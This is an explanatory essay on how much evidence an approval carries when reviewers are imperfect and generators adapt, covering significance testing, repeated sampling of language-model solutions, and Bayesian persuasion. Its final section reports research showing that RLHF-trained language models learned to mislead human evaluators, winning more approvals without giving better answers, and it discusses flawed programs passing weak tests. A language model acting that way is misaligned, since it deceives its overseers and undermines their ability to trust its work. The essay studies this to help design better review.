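In much of science, the reviewer is a significance test. Researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, they claim a finding when the p-value is below 0.05. The false approval rate is therefore 0.05, and the true approval rate is the study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect.

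Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used these quantities to work out what share of claimed findings are true. If *R* is the ratio of real to absent relationships among those that a field tests, 1 − β is the power and α is the significance threshold, the share is

(1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α).

Expressed as odds, this is *R* × (1 − β)/α, which is Bayes' rule with *L* equal to power divided by threshold. Ioannidis's example is a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and a threshold of 0.05, *L* is 12, so a significant result raises a variant's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000.

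Ioannidis then adds bias, *u*, the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. With *u* = 0.10, *t* rises from 0.60 to 0.64, *f* rises from 0.05 to 0.145, and *L* drops to 4.4. A stricter threshold can't fully repair this because, as Ioannidis (2007) points out in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, bias limits the share of true findings however small the other errors become. Here, the likelihood ratio *L* can't exceed 1/*u*, or 10.

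Repetition lowers the probability more than that amount of bias does. Suppose ten teams test the same variant without bias and at least one gets a significant result. For an irrelevant variant, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40, so *L* is 2.5 and the probability becomes 2.5 in 10,000. Ioannidis printed 1.5 in 10,000, which doesn't match the article's formula. *Correction* (Ioannidis, 2022) restored some missing parentheses in a table but did not change this figure.

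The size of these effects is disputed. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that the model's pessimistic conclusion is partly built in, because the model allows no study to supply more than modest evidence. Ioannidis replied that the formulas accept any p-value, not only 0.05. The objection has some force when a reader reduces a study to "significant" or "not significant", because a p-value of 0.0001 is usually much stronger evidence than one of 0.049, and a pass-or-fail report hides the difference.

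Running more studies does harm only when people report just the successes. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. In the gene example, learning that at least two of ten teams found an effect has an *L* of about 12, and learning that at least three did has an *L* of about 86. If exactly one team found it, *L* is about 0.005, which is strong evidence against the variant.

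A single team can also make many attempts on its own data. For each of several common research habits, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at 0.05. If that rate is *f*, then *L* is at most 1/*f*.

| What the researcher is free to do | False approval rate | Highest possible *L* |
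|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond one planned test | 5% | 20 |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 13.0 |
| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| Control for gender or not | 11.7% | 8.5 |
| Drop one of three experimental conditions or not | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| All four | 60.7% | 1.6 |

Using all four freedoms produces a false finding about as often as 18 independent attempts would. Analyses of the same data overlap, so treating them as independent overestimates the chance of a false finding. In another simulation, a researcher tests at 10 observations per group and again after each additional one, stopping when the result is significant or at 50 observations per group. That allows up to 41 tests, which would produce a false finding 88% of the time if they were independent. The simulated rate was 22%, which still lowers the ceiling on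 *L* from 20 to 4.5. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 undergraduates to get approval for an impossible claim. After adjusting for the ages of the participants' fathers, they found that people who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than people who had listened to another song, with a p-value of 0.040. They reported the result truthfully, but at that point in the article they hadn't told readers what else they had tried.

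### A fresh candidate each time

The search through 100,000 gene variants involves far more tests than the ten teams do, but *L* stays at 12 because each variant is tested only once. The search should yield about 6 real findings and 5,000 false ones. Any one finding is probably false, but only because the prior is so low. A pass somewhere in the search is no evidence for the broader claim that at least one variant matters, because with that many tests something will pass whether or not the claim is true.

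The same distinction applies when a language model writes solutions until one passes. The approval may certify that particular solution or a claim about the model, such as "this model can solve this problem". Even if the model can't solve the problem, at least one of thirty attempts will pass with probability 0.96 at *f* = 0.1. A late pass is therefore close to worthless as evidence of the model's ability, even if it is decent evidence about the solution.

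For a single task, the number of attempts doesn't affect the posterior of the candidate that passes. Each new candidate has the same chance *p* of being sound and faces the same reviewer, so the first one to pass has the same posterior as a candidate that passes on a single attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a sound candidate after at most *N* attempts:

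(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ),

where *a* = *pt* is the chance that a candidate is both sound and approved, and *s* is the chance that it is approved at all. The first factor is the posterior, and the second is the chance that anything passes. In the running example, with *p* = 0.3, the chance of getting a sound candidate rises from 0.27 with one attempt to 0.78 with ten, but never exceeds the posterior of 0.79. Trying until something passes is an extreme version of the filtering described earlier, with the generator discarding its rejected work instead of learning to avoid it.

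Across many tasks, the attempt number does matter, because easy tasks finish early. Suppose the generator's candidates are sound 80% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 on both. A candidate passes with probability 0.74 on an easy task and 0.14 on a hard one, so after a few rounds nearly all the unfinished tasks are hard.

| Attempt | Share of unfinished tasks that are hard | Prior for a new candidate | Posterior if it passes |
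|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

*L* is 9 in every row, so a pass at the fifth attempt multiplies the odds by as much as a pass at the first, but the odds before the fifth attempt are much lower. Someone who already knows that a task is hard learns nothing more from the attempt number.

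Real tasks differ this much in difficulty. Iyengar reports that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### How many attempts are worth making?

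With a perfect reviewer, another attempt could only help. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how far this fails to hold when an imperfect reviewer checks computer programs. Many researchers at the time hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough. For problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the reviewer was each problem's original set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its output. To check whether approved programs were correct, the researchers ran the much larger hidden test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They collected at least 200 programs from each model per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

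Approved programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For example, one problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program from CodeGen-6B also rounded every decimal down to a whole number. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

This limits how much repeated attempts can help. If a strong model's first attempt is sound more often than a weak model's approved attempt, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

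The best limit on attempts is often small even when computing costs nothing, because a flawed program that passes may do more harm than having no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each approved program a value of 1 if it was sound and a penalty if it was flawed, then replayed the attempts in 1,000 random orders. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero.

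Their simplified model explains why. With values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of problems are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests approve every sound program and a quarter of flawed ones, so *L* is 4. The posterior probability that a passing program is sound is then 0.84 at the first attempt, 0.58 at the second, 0.42 at the third and 0.38 at the fourth. If accepting a flawed program does as much harm as accepting a sound one does good, a pass is worth accepting only when the posterior is above one half, so the generator should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice as large, the posterior must exceed two thirds, and only the first attempt qualifies.

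The share of passing solutions that were flawed rose sharply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They studied only programming, with tests that people had written.

### What later studies have added

As recently as 2025, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* said that research on repeated sampling had largely left out imperfect reviewers. Several studies have since measured the effects of such reviewers.

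Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the flawed share of a model's approved programs, which is one minus the posterior. Iyengar instead calculated *f*, the share of flawed programs that pass, for 17 models on HumanEval+, and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. If the tests pass every sound program, *L* is about 67 for Vicuna-7B and 3.2 for GPT-4o. Passing the tests is therefore much stronger evidence that a program is sound when it comes from Vicuna-7B, even if GPT-4o's passing programs work more often. The ratios are approximate because the rates are averages over tasks, but they agree with what Zhou and colleagues found when they swapped generators.

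Human checking has also shown the effect of late passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers collect approved mathematical solutions to train language models. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an approved and a rejected solution, then asked human experts to re-examine a sample of the approved ones. The experts found flaws in 28% of approved solutions when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models did the same re-examination, and one of them found flaws in only 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6% of the solutions in these groups. An audit by that model would have detected the upward trend but missed about three quarters of the flaws.

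For a fixed candidate, adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500. One randomly chosen judge approved 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, for an *L* of 1.84. A majority of nine calls to random judges approved 95.5% and 53.4%, which lowered *L* to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were each approved by at least six of the eight judges, and voting made approval of those answers more likely. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' disagreements made voting more useful. Nine calls cut the approval of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the approval of correct ones by 7%, which multiplies *L* by about 1.4.

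Many reviewers give a score instead of a verdict, so the generator's owner can submit the highest-scoring of *N* candidates or keep trying until one exceeds a threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the threshold method does better for the same amount of computing, that both methods reach the same accuracy in the limit, and that results with few attempts generally can't predict results with many. Iyengar's analysis suggests a reason for the last result. As *N* grows, the winning candidate comes from the top of the score range, so its chance of being correct depends on how well the reviewer separates sound from flawed candidates there. A reviewer can do this well on average but poorly at the top, and a small trial contains few candidates from that range.

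The choice of when to stop trying can make approval weaker evidence. *Verifiable pXRD* (2026) describes language-model agents that work out crystal structures from X-ray measurements, with a language model deciding whether a proposed structure is good enough to stop. After its developers refined the instructions, this reviewer sent back only 27.0% of correct structures for another attempt, down from 51.8%. But it also approved 11.9% of incorrect structures, up from 1.7%. *L* therefore fell from about 28 to about 6, even though the reviewer's verdicts were right more often overall. The test contained only 59 incorrect structures, so the rise in *f* reflects an increase from one wrong approval to seven, and the earlier ratio is very uncertain. Still, the result shows how an owner may weaken approval to save computing time, since wrongly rejecting a correct structure leads to another attempt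 while wrongly approving an incorrect one ends the search.

### What must a report of approval disclose?

For a fixed claim, the essential facts are the number of attempts and the verdict on each. These values for ten independent attempts at *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 show that the same approval can mean very different things.

| What the report states | *L* |
|---|---|
| The claim passed on its only attempt | 9 |
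| The claim passed at least once in ten attempts | 1.5 |
| The claim passed exactly once in ten attempts | about 1 in 43 million |
| The claim passed exactly nine times in ten attempts | about 43 million |

A reader who has the full list of independent verdicts doesn't need to know why the attempts stopped, if the decision to stop depended only on the verdicts so far. The stopping rule then contributes the same factor whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels out of *L*. A reader who knows only that something passed does need the stopping rule, because it determines how many chances the claim had.

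The verdicts must also be independent, or the reader must know how they overlap. Ten analyses of one dataset, for example, don't count as ten independent experiments. Researchers who test repeatedly as their data grow can use a stopping rule that guarantees an error rate, but they must choose the rule before they start.

Simmons and colleagues drew up six requirements for authors that would reveal most of the hidden attempts in their simulations. Authors should fix the rule for ending data collection in advance and report it, collect at least 20 observations per group or justify having fewer, list every variable they measured, and report every experimental condition. If they exclude observations or control for another variable, they should also report the result without that exclusion or control. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that these rules rely on honest authors. The rules also don't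 supply *t*, so a reader still has to estimate the study's power.

For a fresh candidate, the report should give the total number of attempts and approvals on that task, including attempts after the first pass. This is useful because the approval rate on a task reveals its prior when *t* and *f* are known:

*p* = (*s* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

If 14% of candidates pass a reviewer with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, then 5% of them are sound, and an approved one has a 0.32 chance of being sound. If 74% pass, then 80% are sound, and the chance for an approved one rises to 0.97. A handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of *s*, and the calculation is wrong if the reviewer's own rates vary from task to task, as Iyengar found they did for the language-model judges on GPQA. Someone who publishes only the tasks on which something passed should also state how many tasks the generator attempted.

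Finally, the report should state what the generator learned between attempts. If it discarded each rejected candidate and started again in the same way, the formulas for repeated trying apply. If it used the rejections to revise its next candidate, it was adapting, and *f* may have risen from one attempt to the next. How much it could adapt depends partly on whether the reviewer gave reasons for each rejection.

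## Can a reviewer who expects adaptation still learn from approval?

In the calculations so far, the reviewer followed a fixed rule, such as approving any program that passes a set of tests, while the generator changed. An informed reviewer instead considers how the generator chose what to submit, and works out the likelihood ratio *L* for proposals chosen that way. For example, if the programmer could read the tests beforehand, an informed reviewer treats a pass as weaker evidence.

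A reviewer who reasons this way can avoid approving proposals that are too likely to be flawed, but can't recover the information that adaptation has removed. How much an approval can still prove depends mostly on how hard it is for the generator to make a flawed proposal look sound.

### Evidence from someone who has picked a side

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on one-sided arguments, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but doesn't have to tell the whole truth. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is real evidence because boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have one. But if there are enough kinds of sign, the arguer can nearly always find a few favorable ones to report, and a listener who takes each one at face value will believe whatever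 the arguer wants.

A listener can judge the statement by comparing how likely the arguer was to make it if the box held a diamond with how likely if it didn't. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. A single heads is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, which the follow-up essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* counts as one bit of evidence, an *L* of 2. Suppose someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

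| How the speaker chose | *L* | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance and would have reported tails too | 8 | 0.89 |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| Names every heads and no tails | 1/16 | 0.06 |

A speaker who names every heads has revealed, by saying nothing about the other seven flips, that they were all tails.

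The Monty Hall problem works in the same way. One of three doors hides a prize. A game-show contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. The contestant's best choice now depends on the host's rule for opening doors, although the contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. If the host always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick and that has no prize behind it, the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the door with the prize, the contestant should stay.

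### Is a one-sided case worth anything?

A clever arguer's convincing case can still be evidence, because there is usually less material to support a false claim than a true one. If arguers can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, then a convincing case has an *L* of 4, even when the arguer chose the conclusion before looking at any evidence. *L* falls to 1 only if arguers can make a convincing case for false claims as often as for true ones.

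The coin's numbers also show how good a case has to be. Suppose half of all boxes contain a diamond and there are ten possible signs of one. Each sign appears, independently of the others, on two thirds of the boxes with diamonds and one third of the empty ones. The arguer names every favourable sign in random order and then stops.

| Signs named so far | Probability of a diamond while the arguer may have more to say | Probability once the arguer has finished |
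|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Yudkowsky described this pattern in a comment under the essay. The listener's confidence rises with each point the arguer makes, then drops when the arguer finishes, because the listener learns there are no more. Five signs leave an informed listener's confidence unchanged, while seven are strong evidence even from a salesman. Another commenter added that listeners often don't need to wait for the end, because most people open with their best points, so a poor opening already counts against their case.

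A listener can interpret silence this way only if they know what the arguer wants. As a third commenter pointed out, someone secretly working for the owner of a rival box could deliberately argue badly for this one. A reviewer who treats a weak proposal as evidence against an idea likewise assumes that the generator was trying to get it approved.

Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. People who care enough about a question to be annoyed by the other side usually know their own side's best arguments already, so they have no reason to think the arguer is hiding more of them. The arguer's evidence should therefore still count.

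In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski raises a mathematical objection to the whole approach. To weigh a statement properly, a listener has to know why the speaker made it, which in the worst case means knowing everything the speaker will say later. Demski connects this difficulty to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about consequences of our knowledge that we haven't worked out. In practice, a reviewer has to use a simplified picture of the generator, and a mistake in that picture can greatly change the conclusion. In the coin example, a listener who thinks the speaker chose the flips in advance, when the speaker is actually naming every heads, will assign a probability of 0.89 when the right answer is 0.06.

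### A judge who knows how the prosecutor works

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets this difficulty aside by assuming that the reviewer knows exactly how the evidence was produced. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely.

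The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the outcome fully and honestly. In this example, the proposal is the claim that the defendant is guilty, and approval is a conviction.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30% and nobody else. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, that is all 300 guilty ones and 300 of the 700 innocent ones. The true approval rate *t* is 1, the false approval rate *f* is 3/7, and *L* is 7/3. When the investigation points to guilt, the prior odds of 3 to 7 become even, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of all defendants even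 though she knows that 70% are innocent.

The prosecutor wouldn't gain from an investigation that implicated more innocent defendants. If it pointed to guilt for half of them, a report of guilt would mean only a 0.46 chance of guilt, and the judge would acquit everyone. A more accurate investigation would also be worse for the prosecutor, because it would lose convictions that the judge was willing to grant.

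If *c* is the lowest probability at which the reviewer will approve, the generator's best plan has

*L* = *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The posterior after an approval is then exactly *c*. It can't be lower, because an informed reviewer knows what the posterior would be and won't approve if it is below *c*.

This also limits how often an informed reviewer can approve. At least half of the convicted defendants must be guilty, and only 300 are guilty, so the judge can convict at most 600. In general, the share of proposals approved can't exceed *p*/*c*. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a prosecutor who could conceal or distort the results would do no better against a judge who understood the situation.

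### Why the judge gains nothing

The judge never convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is below her threshold, but the investigation doesn't make her decisions more accurate. She would have been right 70% of the time if she had acquitted everyone. After the investigation, she correctly convicts 300 of the 1,000 defendants and correctly acquits 400, so she is still right 70% of the time.

The reason is that neither report improves on the decision she would have made anyway. A report of innocence is conclusive, since this investigation never clears a guilty person, but she was already going to acquit. A report of guilt changes her decision, but it leaves the odds of guilt exactly even, where convicting and acquitting are equally good.

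A judge with a fixed rule does much worse. If she convicts whenever the report points to guilt, regardless of how the prosecutor designed the investigation, the prosecutor will design one that always points to guilt.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Posterior given conviction | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 | – | 70% |
| Perfect investigation | 300 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
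| Prosecutor's best plan, informed judge | 300 | 300 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Prosecutor's best plan, judge with a fixed rule | 300 | 700 | 0.30 | 30% |

With the fixed rule, *L* is 1, and the judge would have done better to ignore the report. For a reviewer of this kind, the probability can even fall below 0.30, because shortcuts can lower the prior.

An informed reviewer's floor depends on the accuracy of their information. In the model in Kamenica (2019), *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the judge learns which investigation the prosecutor chose and then sees the result. If she believed that the false approval rate was 3/7 when it was 0.8, she would still convict on a report of guilt, but the probability of guilt would be 0.35.

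Some institutions give reviewers this information. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that major medical journals only consider clinical trials whose designs researchers registered before enrolling patients. In Kamenica's less formal example, employers who know how a school awards grades can work out what a top grade means, even when the school gives it to many students so that more of them find good jobs.

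### Promising to be stricter

The judge could do better if she could commit in advance to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. If the prosecutor believes her, the prosecutor's best plan is now an investigation that points to guilt for one in 21 innocent defendants, so *L* is 21. She convicts a third of all defendants, nine tenths of whom are guilty, and is right 97% of the time instead of 70%. The prosecutor still prefers this to a perfect investigation, which would produce slightly fewer convictions.

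But the promise is hard for the judge to keep. If the prosecutor ignores it and brings a case with a 0.6 chance of guilt, by her own standards she would rather convict than acquit. A prosecutor who expects her to give in has no reason to supply better evidence. The judge needs something that holds her to the promise, such as a law or a reputation she wants to protect.

A fixed rule can therefore be an advantage if the reviewer chooses it with the generator's response in mind. The judge who convicts on any report of guilt fails because her rule ignores how the prosecutor will respond. A rule that demands more than 0.9 can also be too strict when evidence is imperfect, because a judge who insists on 0.99 convicts nobody if no investigation could reach it.

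### What changes when the reviewer can check the facts?

So far, the judge could only listen. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies an audience whose members can also pay to learn the truth after hearing the sender's report. The checks are always accurate, but they cost some members more than others. In the simplest version, everyone accepts at a probability of 0.5 or more.

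A plan like the prosecutor's is especially vulnerable to checks, because a favourable report leaves people at exactly even odds, when they have the most to gain from checking. Half of those who check will find that the report was wrong.

If supplying evidence takes the sender no effort, the prospect of checks can make favourable reports more convincing. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, this happens only when checking is easy enough that more than two thirds of people at even odds would do it. Below that share, a favourable report still leaves the probability at 0.5. Above it, the sender does better by offering stronger evidence, so that fewer people check. When everyone at even odds would check, a favourable report leaves the probability at 0.71. With a prior of 0.30, *L* rises from 2.3 to 5.6.

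When evidence is expensive for the sender to supply, making checks cheaper can instead lead the sender to supply less. People who hear unfavourable or uninformative news may investigate for themselves, and some will discover that the claim is true, so the sender can save money by relying on them.

This can leave the audience worse informed even though more people check. Suppose the prior is 0.30 and the sender's disclosure costs are moderately high. Checking costs then fall, so that the share of people at even odds who would check rises from 70% to 100%. The sender responds by disclosing nothing. By Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas, the share of people who check rises from 42% to 60%, but the share who end up certain of the truth falls from 82% to 60%. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the average total loss from wrong decisions and checking rises from 0.195 to 0.210.

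The result depends on the model's details. Lukyanov and Safaryan compare it with earlier work by Matysková and Montes (2023), in which the sender discloses for free and the audience can buy partial information as well as certainty. In that model, with two possible truths and two possible decisions, cheaper information never makes the audience worse off.

### Does a higher pass mark restore the ratio?

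Many reviewers don't know exactly how the generator works but can see that too much bad work is passing. The obvious response is to raise the pass mark.

Suppose a reviewer scores each proposal and approves those that score above 1. Scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 for sound proposals and 0 for flawed ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both, so *t* is 0.84, *f* is 0.16 and *L* is about 5.3. The generator then learns to raise the scores of flawed proposals without fixing them. The posteriors in the table all assume that 30% of proposals are sound.

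| Mean score of flawed proposals | Pass mark | *t* | *f* | *L* | Posterior given approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 5.3 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.3 | 0.69 |
| 2 | any | same as *f* | same as *t* | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

When flawed scores rise by 1, a pass mark of 2 brings *L* back up to 3.2, but the reviewer rejects half of all sound proposals. Restoring *L* to 5.3 means rejecting three quarters of them. When flawed scores rise by 2, sound and flawed proposals have the same scores, so no pass mark can separate them. If flawed proposals score higher than sound ones, raising the pass mark makes approval even more misleading.

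An informed reviewer can set the pass mark so that every approved proposal has at least an even chance of being sound. Before proposers adapt, that pass mark is 1.42, and 72% of sound proposals pass. If adaptation raises the scores of flawed proposals by 1, the pass mark rises to 2.35, and only 36% of sound proposals pass. If it raises them by 2, no score is good enough, and the reviewer should reject everything. The reviewer can maintain the even-chance standard in each case, but only by rejecting more sound proposals as flawed scores rise.

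These figures also assume that very high scores are rare among flawed proposals. Suppose flawed scores have risen by 1, but 2% of flawed proposals use a trick that always earns the maximum score. Raising the pass mark then increases *L* only up to a mark of about 2.8, where *L* reaches 3.8. At a pass mark of 4, *L* is 1.07, because the share of sound proposals that still pass is barely larger than the share of flawed proposals that use the trick.

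The generator may also respond to the new pass mark. If flawed proposals gain a second point after the reviewer moves the mark from 1 to 2, the reviewer rejects half the sound proposals and *L* is 1. But sound proposals may be able to gain a point too. With a mean of 3 for sound proposals, a mean of 1 for flawed ones and a pass mark of 2, *L* is 5.3 again.

A reviewer can plan for adaptation by raising the standard for approval. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes a result by Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) on tests whose inputs people can falsify with effort. The best test sets its pass mark above the level that qualifies someone, so even qualified people have to make an effort to pass. That effort may only be exaggeration. The test works only if unqualified people are unable or unwilling to exaggerate enough to pass.

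### When passing costs flawed proposals more

Spence (1973) developed the classic model of how the difficulty of sending a signal can keep it informative. As Kamenica and Gentzkow summarise it, people with more ability find it easier to send the message that a high level of education conveys. If a degree takes an able student moderate effort and a less able one enormous effort, only the able student may think it worthwhile. An employer can then learn something from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

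The same argument applies to any review. A generator will work to get a proposal approved if the approval is worth more than the effort. Suppose every sound proposal takes 10 units of effort to pass and every flawed one takes 50. If approval is worth 25, only sound proposals pass. If it is worth 60, they all pass and *L* is 1. To separate sound proposals from flawed ones, approval must be worth more than the effort a sound proposal takes and less than the effort a flawed one takes.

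The effort needed to pass usually varies, so sound and flawed proposals rarely separate this cleanly. For example, the effort might be spread evenly from 0 to 10 for sound proposals and from 0 to 50 for flawed ones.

| What approval is worth to the generator | *t* | *f* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example approval proves less as it becomes more valuable, as in Frankel and Kartik's model of exaggeration.

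Charging all proposers the same fee can help because it reduces what they gain from approval. When approval is worth 25, a fee of 15 reduces the gain to 10 and raises *L* from 2 back to 5. A fee of 20 leaves *L* at 5 but drives away half of the sound proposals. No fee helps if flawed proposals are as easy to get approved as sound ones, because the same share of each will pay it.

A reviewer should ask for evidence that is easy to provide when a proposal is sound and hard to provide when it isn't. For example, a manufacturer of reliable machines can offer a long warranty cheaply because it expects few repairs, while a manufacturer of bad machines would lose money on one. Neat formatting and a confident tone are poor evidence because they take about as much effort for a bad proposal as for a sound one.

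Relying on such a cost difference may also limit how much the reviewer can test. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer with a worker on probation. At each moment, the employer can hire the worker, fire them or run another costly test. A bad worker sees which test the employer has chosen and can imitate a good worker at a cost. To deter imitation, the employer has to test less intensively than she otherwise could, so she learns more slowly even if no imitation occurs.

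An employer's choice of tests also depends on whether she can commit to future decisions. If she can't, she mostly uses tests that can produce only passes, which lead to hiring, or only failures, which lead to firing. If she can commit, she uses the same test throughout probation, even when she is almost certain what kind of worker she has.

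## What happened to human approval when language models were trained on it?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a language model's answers and train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

The language model therefore adapts to human reviewers, even though most of its feedback comes from a program that imitates them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to directly measure how this affects the reviewers' false approval rate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they had people judge a model's answers from before and after training.

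### The experiment

One task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. The model picked one of two answers to each question and argued for it. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems, for which the model wrote Python programs. Both tasks had an answer key. Several people working without a time limit had settled the right answers to the QuALITY questions, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of the tests for its problem, an average of 34 per problem.

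The researchers trained on the questions twice, each time with a different reward model. The first was a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and the other was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This stood in for their human reviewers, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

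For each task, people judged the answers to 250 questions or problems. The 35 evaluators for the questions could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. The 10 evaluators for the programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after training. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

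| Training | Change in approval rate | False approval rate | Share of all verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The answers themselves hardly improved. With the general reward model, the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points while approvals rose by 9.4.

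Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for most evaluators, including 71% and 76% of those in the two question settings and nine of the ten programmers. The evidence for the programs is the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.049 across only ten people.

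### How much did an approval still prove?

*L* is at most 1/*f*, so the higher false approval rates lower its maximum from 2.1 to 1.4 with the general reward model, from 2.4 to 1.5 with the task-specific one, and from 3.4 to 2.1 for programs. The actual ratios must be below these maximums, because the evaluators also failed to approve many correct answers.

Wen and colleagues did not report the true approval rate, but their error rates allow an estimate. A verdict is wrong if the reviewer rejects a sound answer or approves a flawed one, so

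error rate = *p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The missing quantity is *p*, the share of correct answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique and partial replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, puts *p* at about 52% before training and 50% after training with the general reward model. For the programs, it puts *p* at about 35% before training. The estimates below also use 52% and 50% for the task-specific run, since it started from the same model, and assume that the programs stayed at 35%.

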